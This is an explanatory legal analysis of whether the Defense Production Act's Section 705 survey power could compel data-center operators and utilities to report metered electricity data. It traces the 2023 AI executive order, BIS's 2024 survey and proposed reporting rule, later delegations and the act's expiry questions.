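# Could the Defense Production Act's survey power compel electricity data from data-center operators and utilities?

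## The 2023 order, the 2024 survey and the law behind them

The Defense Production Act (the act) is a 1950 US law that lets the President direct, fund and question private industry for national defense. Section 705 lets the government make companies fill in questionnaires, produce records and testify. In October 2023, President Joe Biden used this power in Executive Order 14110 (the 2023 order), which required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing the most powerful AI models and from anyone holding a very large cluster of computers. President Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but Section 705 remained law because an executive order cannot repeal a statute.

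Those companies did not have to report electricity data. The firms that run data-center buildings and the utilities that supply them hold metered energy data, which are readings for one site, building or tenant over stated intervals. Whether the government could use Section 705 to demand those readings depends first on the text of the statute, and then on how far the Commerce Department had already extended its use.

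### The act and its three surviving titles

Congress passed the act after the Korean War broke out, when the broad executive powers of the Second World War had lapsed, according to *The AI Executive Order* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The act originally had seven titles. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, says Congress renewed only three of them in 1953, ending the powers to requisition property, fix prices and wages, settle labor disputes and control consumer and real estate loans.

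Only Titles I, III and VII remain. Under Title I, the President can make a company fill defense orders before its other orders, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. Title III provides financial support, such as loan guarantees, to expand production needed for national defense. Title VII contains the definitions and general powers, including those in Section 705.

The act has always had an expiration date, which Congress keeps moving. In December 2025, lawmakers moved it from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). By mid-September it had moved again, to December, according to Phillips's *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (2026).

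### Section 705, clause by clause

*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, in the U.S. Code, gives the President this power while the act is in effect and "for a period of two years thereafter". On its face, then, a lapse in the act would not immediately end the government's right to ask questions. An editorial note in the Code makes this a little less clear, because it cites the act's general termination clause for the end of Section 705 as well.

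An executive order of March 2012 delegated the President's survey power to the Secretary of Commerce, who delegated it to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs these surveys. A 1974 order gave the Secretary of Energy the President's functions under the act that concern the production, use and distribution of energy.

The President may obtain information, require reports, require a company to keep records, inspect its books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. He may do this "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", so a questionnaire sent with a letter is enough. The record-keeping clause could be important for electricity data. A company cannot report hourly readings that it never stored, but under this wording the government could require it to start storing them.

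All of this may come from "any person", which *The Defense Production Act of 1950* defines to include corporations, associations and state or local government agencies.

The act limits the purposes of the survey power more than it limits who can be surveyed. Congress originally let the President obtain information as "necessary or appropriate", in his discretion, to enforce or administer the act. Under that wording, the information has to support another function of the act, such as deciding whose orders get priority. BIS bases its questionnaires on a sentence Congress added in 2003, which makes clear that the power also covers "industry studies" of how well the US industrial base can support the national defense.

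The Act also defines "national defense" broadly. The term covers programs for "military and energy production or construction", homeland security, stockpiling, space, aid to foreign militaries and infrastructure, and any directly related activity. It also includes emergency preparedness and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". An electricity survey would have to serve one of these purposes, which do not include a general wish to know how much power AI uses.

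Congress then attached two conditions and told the President to write regulations that guarantee both. A competent authority must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry. The government must also have made sure that "no adequate and authoritative data are available" from a federal or other responsible agency (the no-adequate-data condition). BIS's regulation treats the second condition slightly differently, ruling out questions that duplicate adequate data already available *to BIS*. When BIS issued the regulation in the Federal Register (2015), it explained that a survey may ask for information identical to what another agency holds if BIS cannot get it from that agency. This difference matters for electricity because the Energy Information Administration (EIA) is responsible for collecting electricity statistics. It hardly mattered for AI models, on which no agency kept statistics.

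A company that willfully refuses to answer commits a crime, and BIS treats the answers as confidential.

### What an ordinary survey looks like

An industrial base survey is a mandatory questionnaire that BIS sends to companies to assess whether US industry can support national defense. Another government agency, often a branch of the military, requests a study of an industry. BIS and that agency then choose whom to question, and the White House budget office reviews the questionnaire before it goes out. The questions usually cover employment, suppliers, customers, finances and research. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces Industrial Base Survey of American Semiconductor Supply Chain* describes a fairly typical survey, which the department planned to start in January 2024 by asking how US companies source older types of chip.

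BIS also surveys companies that do not make the product under study. It wrote in a 2015 Federal Register notice that a supplier of raw materials or components "several transactions removed" from the product may have relevant information and, if so, would receive the survey. This policy predates the AI boom and was not written with chatbots or power companies in mind.

### What the 2023 order required

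An executive order binds officials, but it can bind a private company only if the Constitution or Congress has given the President that power, as Morrison Foerster noted within weeks of when Biden signed the 2023 order. Biden cited the Defense Production Act as his authority for the reporting duties. Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two separate duties.

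One fell on companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose AI models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The developers had to report on

- their training activities, current and planned, and how they protected them from attack;
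- who owned and held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to find a model's dangerous abilities and flaws.

The other duty fell on any company, individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster, whether or not it trained models. The holder had to report the acquisition, development or possession, along with the existence and location of each cluster and its total computing power. These items describe the equipment but not what the machines are doing, which an electricity meter could help to show.

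The order set interim thresholds to apply until Commerce set its own. A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. A cluster was covered if its theoretical maximum reached 10^20 operations per second. At that rate, a cluster would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run below their theoretical peak, so they would take longer.

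Section 4.2 also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model. For this part, Biden relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a statute for dealing with foreign threats in a declared national emergency, rather than Section 705 of the Defense Production Act. The foreign customers are enough to explain that choice, and it does not prove that anyone thought Section 705 too weak. But this was the only place where the order sought to make a supplier report on its customers, so the order is no precedent for using the Defense Production Act to question one company about another's computing.

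### The survey of January 2024

The order dates from October 30, 2023. The 2024 survey, which carried it out, went to companies on January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline. That same day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke publicly about using the act to make technology companies tell the government about their largest models, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024).

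BIS later explained that it had sent the survey to companies that, as far as it could tell, were building models that might count as dual-use foundation models, or had plans to build them. These companies were the first of two groups covered by the order. The second was anyone who possessed a large enough computing cluster, but nothing in BIS's description suggests that companies that merely owned the hardware received the survey.

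A year after the order, the U.S. Department of Commerce reported that companies had notified it of their red-team results, their training plans and the large computing clusters they possessed. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) account of who received the survey, these were model developers describing their own hardware. BIS called the exercise a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

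### The proposed reporting rule

BIS proposed turning the one-time survey into an ongoing reporting requirement. It announced the proposed rule on September 9, 2024, and published it in the Federal Register (2024) two days later, with comments due by October 11. The rule would have added a section on AI to BIS's existing survey regulations.

Each quarter, a US company or individual would have to email BIS a short notice if they had conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations, had acquired, developed or come into possession of a large-scale computing cluster, or planned to do any of these in the next six months. *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024), a post on the law firm blog Inside Government Contracts, pointed out that intent alone was therefore enough to trigger the duty. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer them. It would have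 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to respond to requests for clarification. A company that dropped below the thresholds would still have to confirm, for seven quarters in a row, that it had nothing new to report.

BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It estimated the total burden on new respondents at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each if all 15 were new. A survey of data-center operators and utilities would differ in scale because it would go to companies that BIS had not counted.

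The proposal also changed what counts as a cluster.

| | The 2023 order (interim) | The proposed reporting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter" | No such condition |
| Networking between machines | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Theoretical maximum for AI training | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |

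The higher networking speed narrows the definition, and so does the phrase about sparsity, a chip feature that skips zeros in a calculation and doubles the rated speed. Morrison Foerster cited a rating of 1,979 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100, then a leading AI chip. That rating assumes sparsity, and at that speed about 50,500 chips reach the threshold. Without sparsity, it takes roughly 101,000 chips.

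Dropping the single-building condition has the opposite effect. The order limited a cluster to machines inside one data center, but under the proposal machines in two neighboring buildings could form one cluster if the link between them was fast enough. That definition is sensible if the aim is to find out who can train a large model, but it makes electricity data harder to collect, because meters follow buildings and grid connections, and one cluster might span several of these.

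BIS listed four topics for its questions, and energy use was not among them. Three repeated the order's list for model developers: training, weights and red-team results. The fourth was other information on the safety and reliability of the models, or on "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". BIS left the list open, though, since its questions had to address these topics "but may not be limited to" them.

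Oddly, the four topics also omit the facts the order itself sought about clusters, their location and total computing power. BIS repeated them in its introduction to the proposal, but it would probably have needed the open-ended wording to ask about them when a company owned a cluster but trained no models. A question about a cluster's power draw would have been a modest addition to questions about its location and capacity. It would still have gone only to companies that had to file a notice, because the open-ended wording didn't expand who had to answer.

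### How BIS tied AI reports to national defense

Section 705 is a means of carrying out the act, whose purpose is national defense, so BIS had to explain why a red-team report on a commercial chatbot was a defense matter. Lawyers at Inside Government Contracts suggested that this may be why the proposal emphasized national security so explicitly.

BIS argued in its Federal Register notice that makers of aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI models to improve their products, and that dual-use foundation models could improve them further. Other countries are building such models into their militaries, and the act treats the international competitiveness of US industry as part of its ability to support defense. BIS concluded that the government must be ready to ensure that defense manufacturers can get these models, so it has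 to know how many companies are developing them, plan to, or "have the computing hardware necessary" to do so.

The remaining reasons concern the models themselves. An unreliable model is dangerous in a weapon, the military cannot depend on a model that an enemy could disable or manipulate, and hostile states or groups might use models to build weapons.

This is a fairly sound case for questioning AI developers, because each kind of information matches a decision the government might take. Hardware has a much smaller part in it. BIS wanted to know about clusters because a cluster is the capacity to produce a model, and it gave no further reason. To justify asking about electricity, BIS would also have to argue that power supply limits how much of that capacity US companies can build or use, and that the government cannot judge the industrial base without knowing the limit. BIS did not make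 that argument in 2024. The argument is not far-fetched, and the words "energy production" in the act's definition of national defense may support it, but BIS would have to make it from the beginning.

### From AI developers to the electricity meter

AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the models. Cloud companies own large numbers of computers and rent access to them. Colocation providers supply space, power and cooling to tenants who own the computers inside. Utilities deliver electricity to the site and bill for it. A data-center operator is any company that runs the building, whether for tenants or for its own machines. One company can have several of these roles. Google, for example, develops models, rents out computing and operates its own data centers.

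The 2023 order explicitly covered AI developers. It also covered cloud companies that possessed a large enough cluster, and BIS's press release described the proposed rule as a requirement for leading AI developers and cloud providers. It is less clear whether the order covered colocation providers. A colocation provider houses the cluster and supplies its power, but the tenant owns the machines, and BIS's proposal did not define "possession". On an ordinary reading, only the tenant possesses the cluster. A utility does not acquire, develop or possess a cluster on any reading.

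To require metered energy data from colocation providers and utilities, BIS or another agency with the delegated power would therefore have to write a new survey, not just add a question to the old one. The new survey would be addressed to companies that neither build models nor own the computers. The agency would have to give it a defense purpose of its own and show that adequate data are not already available. The legal question is whether Section 705 allows such a survey.

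## What the 2025 rescission ended and what powers remain

Trump revoked the 2023 order, along with many others, in Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which set a policy of keeping the United States dominant in AI. He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order, and the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that conflicted with the new policy.

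These two orders ended Commerce's instruction to collect reports on AI models and computing clusters, but not its power to collect them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed reporting rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), traces that power to Executive Order 13603 of March 2012, which Trump has kept. The 2023 order only told BIS to use an existing power for a new purpose, so BIS doesn't need another AI order to survey data centers, just as it doesn't need a special order to survey drug makers.

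A survey that resembled AI safety regulation would be hard to reconcile with Order 14179, but a survey about electricity might be easier to justify. On the day he revoked the 2023 order, Trump declared a national energy emergency in Executive Order 14156. According to the law firm Covington, that order encourages agencies to consider emergency powers, including those in the act, to deal with limits on energy supply.

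### The proposed rule and later surveys

BIS never finalized the proposed reporting rule, and a proposed rule isn't binding, so companies have no duty to send BIS quarterly reports. On July 20, 2026, eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's continuously updated edition, still listed only sections 702.1 to 702.6 in Part 702, which contains BIS's survey regulations. None of those sections is about AI.

BIS does not appear to have formally withdrawn the proposal either. BIS built it on the 2023 order's definitions and instructions, so reviving it would require a new explanation for them.

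The survey program has continued. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requested renewal of its clearance for surveys, apparently in August 2025. The request lists a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment" among the surveys BIS had carried out since the previous renewal, along with surveys on flu vaccines and older chips. The AI assessment is probably the 2024 survey under its formal name. In November 2026, BIS and the Department of War (the Pentagon) announced a survey of about 500 organizations on 3D printing for defense, according to Newsroom America.

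There is no public sign of a new AI or data-center survey since 2024. BIS sends its surveys by letter, so a small one could go unnoticed, though one sent to hundreds of data-center operators and utilities probably could not.

### Who could sign a survey of utilities

*Executive Order 13603* (2012) divides the President's powers under the act among the departments. Section 104(d) requires Commerce to study how well US industries can support national defense. Commerce must also analyze how emergencies would affect production, "taking into account the entire production system, including shortages of resources". A study of whether data centers can get enough power would fit this duty fairly well.

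Section 201 divides the power to prioritize defense orders and allocate supplies among federal departments. In the original text, the Department of Energy has authority over "all forms of energy", and Commerce has authority over the materials, services and facilities that the order assigns to no other department. The order's definition of energy covers electricity, including its use and distribution. Under this division, Commerce has authority over a data center's building and computers, and Energy has authority over the electricity it uses.

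Section 802(a) of the order gives department heads almost all the President's powers under Title VII, including Section 705, for use "in carrying out the delegated authorities". A department can therefore ask questions to do the work the President has delegated to it. Commerce can ask about the condition of an industry, and Energy can ask about the supply and use of power.

Commerce's power to issue subpoenas for its industry studies is less clear. Section 802(b) specifically grants the subpoena power for work under Part II of the order (priorities and allocations), Part III (loans, purchases and subsidies), one reporting duty in Part VII, and the Treasury's reviews of foreign investment. It does not list Part I, which contains section 104(d), the basis for Commerce's studies.

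This omission could mean that Commerce may send a mandatory questionnaire for an industry study but may not subpoena a company that ignores it. Commerce could reply that section 802(a) already delegates everything in Title VII except a few named powers, and that the list only illustrates what the delegation "shall include". The narrow reading seems stronger, because the drafters had little reason to name particular parts of the order if the subpoena power applied to all of them.

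BIS has not accepted any such limit. Its regulations, *15 CFR Part 702*, allow it to subpoena anyone who fails to answer a survey. It could also avoid the dispute by tying the survey to Part II. For example, Commerce might need to know which data centers are short of power before deciding whose equipment orders should come first. A company would also have difficulty relying on the omission because Order 13603, by its terms, creates no right that a private party can enforce against the government. The company could still argue that an official cannot use a power the President never delegated.

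The Department of Energy has a clearer claim to the subpoena power because its authority over energy comes from Part II. However, section 202 allows a department to use its Part II authority only for programs that a designated secretary has found, in writing, to be necessary or appropriate for national defense. The Secretary of Energy makes that finding for energy production, distribution and use. It is debatable whether a request for information alone requires the finding, but a careful Secretary would make it anyway.

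### The two amendments of 2026

Trump has widened the energy delegations in Order 13603 twice. The first change was to section 203, which covers a separate power to direct materials, equipment and services toward maximizing domestic energy supplies. The Secretary of Commerce originally held this power, while the Secretary of Energy decided which supplies were critical and essential. On March 13, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14391, *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), which gave the Secretary of Energy the power as well and let either secretary use it without the other.

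Order 14156, on the energy emergency, had suggested that department heads should send the President a recommendation before using certain powers. In Order 14391, Trump clarified that they need to do so only when the power belongs to the President alone and he has not delegated it. A secretary with a delegated survey power can therefore use it directly. Covington suggested that Order 14391 could also gradually move energy policy under the act from Commerce to Energy, with important consequences for the grid and data centers' energy supply chains.

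Trump made the second change on September 8, in an order with the same title as the first, *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act*. He added the Secretary of the Interior to the energy delegations in sections 201 and 202. Interior and Energy now each have independent authority over the forms of energy "under their purview". Interior, Commerce and Energy all hold the section 203 power, which now includes deciding what is critical and essential. If Interior and Energy disagree about energy allocations, the dispute normally goes first to the National Energy Dominance Council, a White House body.

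Neither amendment mentions Section 705 or changes section 104(d) or Part VIII. They still matter for surveys, because a department head's power to ask questions depends on the work the President has assigned. Interior can now ask about energy for its own work under the act, but it would have a weak claim to question an ordinary utility about a data center's consumption, since it mostly deals with energy on federal land and offshore. The Department of Energy is the more natural department to question the utility.

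### Energy's older delegation

The Secretary of Energy's 1974 delegation is broader. Section 4 of the Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 11790* (1974), as amended in 1978, gives the Secretary all the President's authority under the act as it relates to energy, except the authority in Section 708, which covers voluntary agreements with industry. The Secretary needs no approval from the President or any other official to use this authority, and the order sets no separate limit on subpoenas.

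This delegation fits metered energy data better than any other delegation does, because meter readings record energy use. It would cover questions to both data-center operators and utilities.

It is a little unclear how Order 11790 and Order 13603 interact. The version of Order 11790, issued in 1974, on govinfo, the government's document site, applies "notwithstanding" Executive Order 12919 of 1994. President Barack Obama revoked Order 12919 when he signed Order 13603, but the reference remains, so Order 11790 does not expressly override Order 13603. However, section 803 of Order 13603 keeps earlier orders in effect unless they are inconsistent with it, and the notes to the act in Title 50 of the U.S. Code still list the 1974 delegation.

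Both orders make the Department of Energy responsible for energy. They conflict only if the limits in Order 13603, such as the required written finding, also apply when the Secretary acts under the older delegation. The Secretary could avoid most of this uncertainty by citing both orders and meeting the stricter conditions.

### Commerce, Energy or both

Either the Commerce Department or the Energy Department could probably authorize the survey, but Commerce would have a stronger case for questioning data-center operators, and Energy for questioning utilities. Commerce can treat data centers as an industry whose capacity matters to defense, and it can question utilities as suppliers to that industry. Energy can question utilities about their main business and data-center operators as large users of electricity.

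The safest choice would be a joint survey, in which the Department of Energy requests the study and BIS sends the questionnaire, much as BIS does for the military. Section 6 of Order 11790 allows the Secretary of Energy to pass the delegated authority to another department.

BIS would also bring its existing regulations to a joint survey. Part 702 supplies the safeguards that Congress required before anyone uses Section 705, but only for BIS. If Energy signed alone, it would have to identify or issue its own regulation with those safeguards.

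### When the power expires

All of this depends on the act remaining in force. Congress has renewed parts of it at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service, but it let the act lapse in October and November 2025.

After two short renewals, Congress used a stopgap spending bill to keep the Defense Production Act from lapsing again. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August text of the bill's extensions, moves the act's expiration date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. Trump signed the bill on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). As of December 5, there was no sign of a further extension.

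Section 705 may not end on the same day. Under its own text, it continues for two years "thereafter", but the sunset clause, in the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter*, ends all of Title VII except three sections, which do not include Section 705. The table gives the last date for Section 705 under each reading, for each expiry date Congress set for the act.

| Law setting the date | If Section 705 ends with the act | If it lasts two more years |
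|---|---|---|
| 2018 renewal | September 30, 2025 | September 30, 2027 |
| November 2025 renewal | January 30, 2026 | January 30, 2028 |
| December 2025 renewal | September 30, 2026 | September 30, 2028 |
| September 2026 stopgap | December 11, 2026 | December 11, 2028 |

Section 705 arguably lasts two years longer than the rest of the act, because the word "thereafter" in its time limit would have no effect if the section always ended with the act. Courts generally try to give every phrase in a statute some effect. They also often prefer a specific rule to a general one, and Section 705's own time limit is more specific than a clause ending most of a title.

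The case for an immediate end is that the sunset clause terminates all of Section 705, including the two-year phrase. Congress also had a chance to exempt Section 705 from the sunset and did not. In 2003, a single law added the sentence on industry studies to Section 705 and exempted Section 707, which shields companies from liability for obeying orders under the act.

This history isn't decisive. Congress may have left Section 705 off the list because an exemption would have made it permanent and two extra years were enough. The note in the Code that directs readers to the sunset clause isn't decisive either, because editors wrote it and Congress did not enact it.

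The two-year reading is probably better, but it would help a new electricity survey less than it first appears. The government can demand information only to enforce or administer the act. After a lapse, it would still have to handle old contracts, loans and possible violations, and two years is a sensible period for finishing that work. BIS could argue that industry studies are a separate purpose and can also continue. But a utility that received its first questionnaire in 2027, under an expired act, would have a fairly good reason to challenge it.

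A survey already under way on December 11 would raise a similar problem. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, written during the 2025 lapse, points out that the sunset clause protects the carrying out of contracts and other obligations "entered into" before the act expires. That wording fits a defense contract better than an unanswered questionnaire, because a company does not enter into a duty that the government imposes on it.

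Congress could repair a lapse afterward. It backdated renewals in 1991 and 1992 to the days the act had expired, according to the notes to the sunset clause. Backdating might validate a survey sent during the gap, but it could not criminalize an earlier refusal to answer, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

### A similar power without an expiry date

Another statute, 10 U.S.C. 4818 (*Data Collection Authority of President*), gives the President almost the same power to demand information. It has a similar condition that adequate data not already be available, and willful refusal can also lead to a year in prison. Unlike Section 705, it has no expiry date, and the Defense Production Act's sunset clause does not apply to it.

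It would still be a poor replacement for an electricity survey. The President may use it only to carry out certain chapters of the military code on the defense industrial base. Its definition of national defense includes military and atomic energy programs but leaves out energy production in general, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. A survey of the power supply to data centers that run military systems might qualify, but a national survey of commercial data centers would be much harder to justify.

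The delegations described above would not help either, because Orders 13603 and 11790 delegate powers under the Defense Production Act, and 10 U.S.C. 4818 is a separate law. The President would have to use section 4818 personally or rely on a different delegation.

### The bill to renew the act until 2031

The House has been considering a longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688). The bill would extend the Defense Production Act until September 30, 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That would make the two-year question irrelevant for some time.

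The bill would also raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000, both for refusing to provide information and for unlawfully disclosing confidential answers. Even the higher fine would be small for a company that spends billions of dollars on data centers.

The bill would bar the President from using Section 705 to obtain sensitive personal information, defined as information whose loss or disclosure could cause harm, embarrassment or unfairness. Hourly electricity readings from a data center would rarely meet that definition. A utility's broader customer records might, so a survey would have to cover data-center accounts and exclude households.

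Under another part of the bill, the President could use the Title I power to prioritize orders only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. If Energy or another department justified a survey as preparation for using that power, it might have to connect its questions to one of these events. The energy emergency that Trump declared in 2025 could provide that connection while it remained in force.

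The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 on April 15, 2026. By August 13, nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate, and the September stopgap changed only the act's expiry date. The Congressional Research Service's description of H.R. 7688 mentions no change to whom the government may question under Section 705, so even a full renewal would leave open whether the power reaches data-center operators and utilities.

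## The case that the act already reaches data centers and utilities

The case for an electricity survey starts with Section 705, which lets the President obtain information from "any person", not just defense contractors. Supporters would also have to show that electricity is a proper subject for the act and that a court would enforce the request.

### Who counts as a person

The act's definition of a "person", on govinfo, includes "any other organized group of persons", so it covers every kind of company that an electricity survey would cover. Colocation providers and investor-owned utilities are corporations, a rural electric cooperative is a corporation or an association, and a city-owned utility is part of a local government, which also counts as a person.

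Congress defined "defense contractor" separately, as someone with a contract to supply the United States with goods or services for national defense, but did not use that term in Section 705. Courts usually assume that Congress means different things by different words in the same statute, so a utility could not easily refuse a survey on the ground that it has no defense contract.

The definitions also help the case for covering colocation providers, which the 2023 order may have missed because they do not possess their tenants' computers. Under the act, "facilities" include all types of buildings except farms, places of worship and private homes, along with "services relating to the use of any such building". Supplying tenants with space, power and cooling closely matches that description of services. Title I lets the President allocate facilities for defense, so the building falls within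 the act regardless of who owns the computers inside.

All this shows only who may receive the questions. The government would still need a defense reason for asking about electricity.

### How energy enters the act

The act's text supports covering electricity more clearly than AI, because its definition of national defense includes energy production. The definition covered only atomic energy until 1992, when Congress removed the word "atomic." In 2003 Congress added the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure, meaning systems "so vital to the United States" that losing them would cripple national security, including economic security. The power grid is an obvious example.

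National defense also includes emergency preparedness, which Congress defined using the Stafford Act, a disaster-relief law. Morrison Foerster quotes the part of that definition that includes emergency restoration of "vital utilities". A survey to learn which data centers a utility should reconnect first after an attack, and how much power each would need, would fit this part closely.

The act also grants a power specific to energy. In 1975, after the Arab oil embargo, Congress added Section 101(c), the power to maximize domestic energy supplies, which the departments of Energy, Commerce and Interior now share. The U.S. Code requires the President to find first that the materials, equipment or services he wants to direct are scarce, critical and essential to producing, moving or conserving energy, or to building energy facilities. He must also find that the work cannot reasonably go ahead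 without this power.

Findings like these need evidence. Data centers compete with power plants and substations for transformers and switchgear, so an official deciding whether transformers are scarce would want to know how much power data centers draw, and where. Section 705 covers information "necessary or appropriate" to administering the act, and data on that power use is a fairly direct example. Since 1978, the Department of Energy has had a procedure for making some of these findings, in Part 216 of its rules in the Code of Federal Regulations. The Department of the Interior adopted nearly the same procedure in its *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on December 4.

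A separate section, 50 U.S.C. 4516, designates energy as a "strategic and critical material". Congress enacted it in 1980 with a proviso that the designation gives the President no new authority over the "mandatory allocation or pricing" of electricity or any fuel. The proviso, in the U.S. Code's *Designation of energy as a strategic and critical material*, doesn't limit the collection of information. According to the Code's notes, Congress removed a second limit in 2009 that had kept the designation from drawing the government into producing energy itself. A supporter could fairly argue that Congress knew how to withhold powers over electricity and chose to withhold only rationing and price control. But the section doesn't grant a power to collect information, so it is most useful for answering a utility that claims electricity lies outside the act altogether.

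On this reading, a utility fits the act's definition of national defense more directly than an AI developer does. The definition includes energy production, whereas in 2024 BIS had to link commercial chatbots to weapons and intelligence systems to connect them to national defense. A utility that only delivers power it buys fits less directly, but the definition also covers "any directly related activity". The case for reaching data-center operators is harder because they use energy rather than produce it. The government would have to rely partly on how their demand affects everyone else's supply and partly on the defense value of the computing they house.

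Section 101(c) could also matter if the act expires. The 1975 law that created it provides that the act's expiration "shall not affect" the President's authority under Section 101(c) unless Congress expressly decides otherwise. If Section 705 does last two years longer than the rest of the act, an energy survey in that period would still support a power that is in force, which most other surveys would not. However, the surviving power seems to be the 1975 version, which covered materials and equipment but not services.

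### The April 2026 determinations

On April 20, 2026, Trump signed five determinations under Section 303, the part of Title III that lets the government buy goods, commit to buying them, or otherwise pay to expand their production. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Invokes War Powers, Issues Determinations on Energy Grid*, they cover the grid, large-scale energy infrastructure, natural gas, coal and petroleum.

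In the White House's 2026 determination on the grid, *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act*, Trump found that "aging and constrained electric grid infrastructure" is a growing threat to national defense. He listed transformers, transmission lines, substations, high-voltage circuit breakers and the steel for transformer cores among the items essential to defense. The White House's determination on large-scale infrastructure was broader, covering engineering, site preparation, permitting and "enabling infrastructure".

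Neither document mentions data centers or Section 705, or requires utilities to do anything. Both concern the supply of equipment and infrastructure rather than electricity use. But they are formal presidential findings that the grid matters to national defense, and courts rarely question such findings.

Trump also directed the Secretary of Energy to carry them out with purchases and financial commitments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* notes that the department will need an implementation plan, and that Congress gave it $375 million for 2026 to strengthen the supply chain for transformers and other grid components. To plan where to spend such money, the department would need to know where demand is growing fastest. That is probably the government's best reason for wanting site-level readings, since they would directly inform decisions under Title III.

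President Biden shared Trump's view of the grid. He made a determination on transformers and grid components in June 2022, and in the White House's *Memorandum on Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303* (2022) he tied the industrial base for clean energy to national security. Trump has continued in the same direction since April. Jeyaretnam (2026) reported in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* that Trump officially determined in October that shortfalls in energy production were a national defense risk.

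Critics also describe this trend. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that administrations of both parties have subsidized favored industries under "an ever-expanding definition of national defense". A government lawyer could argue that Congress knew presidents were using the act this way for energy and kept renewing it. That argument is weakened by the latest renewals, which were only short extensions. The longer renewal before the House is slightly better evidence because it would expand the definition of national defense, though mainly to emphasize public health, according to the Congressional Research Service.

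### What the 2003 amendment changed

Commerce had surveyed industries since the 1980s, but until December 2003 a company could ask which loan, contract or priority order a questionnaire was meant to support. Congress then gave the surveys a firmer legal basis by adding a sentence on industry studies. Under the text in the U.S. Code, the President's authority "includes" obtaining information for such studies.

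The word "includes" suggests that Congress was confirming a power it thought the President already had. Whether or not that's right, a study is now a lawful purpose in itself, so the government doesn't need to be planning a particular purchase or order. This makes it easier to ask about electricity before anyone has decided what to do about a shortage.

The sentence also doesn't limit who can supply the facts for a study. The study must be about the industrial base, but BIS can still question "any person". Even if a court doubted that a utility was part of the industrial base, BIS could therefore question it as part of a study of whether US data centers can meet defense needs, because the utility holds relevant records.

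There is a fairly good case that data centers are part of the industrial base. The act defines the "domestic industrial base" as domestic sources that provide materials or services for national defense, or that "would be reasonably expected to" do so, in peacetime as well as in war. Congress shortened the term from "domestic defense industrial base" in 2009. Section 705 refers instead to the "United States industrial base", which the act does not define, but a court would probably look to the definition of the similar term for guidance.

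The 2003 law that confirmed the power to study industry also widened the meaning of national defense, adding the clause on protecting and restoring critical infrastructure in its next section. Because Congress made both changes together, the two provisions naturally apply to each other, which supports an electricity survey.

### Surveys of suppliers, customers and service companies

The 3D-printing survey that the Pentagon and BIS began in November 2026 reaches well beyond the factories that print parts for weapons. It also goes to printer manufacturers, powder manufacturers, and service providers, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026). The questions cover capital spending, supplies of powder and other feedstock, software, and how heavily each company uses its machines.

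The question about machine use is a useful comparison for metered energy data because a data center's hourly electricity load roughly measures how hard its machines are working. If BIS can ask a printing company how much of the time its printers run, it could probably ask a data-center operator a similar question and accept meter readings as the answer.

BIS has also questioned customers. Its survey on older types of chip went to businesses that buy the chips as well as those that make them. For a 2010 study of counterfeit electronics, BIS collected answers from distributors, brokers and circuit-board assemblers as well as chip makers and military contractors. In both cases, companies that had not made the product had information about it.

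Commerce has probably come closest to the electricity sector with its 2020 investigation of imported transformers and the electrical steel in their cores. It opened the investigation under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which addresses whether imports threaten national security. The investigation is good evidence that Commerce treats grid equipment as a security matter, but weaker evidence about Section 705, because it concerned trade in equipment rather than electricity use.

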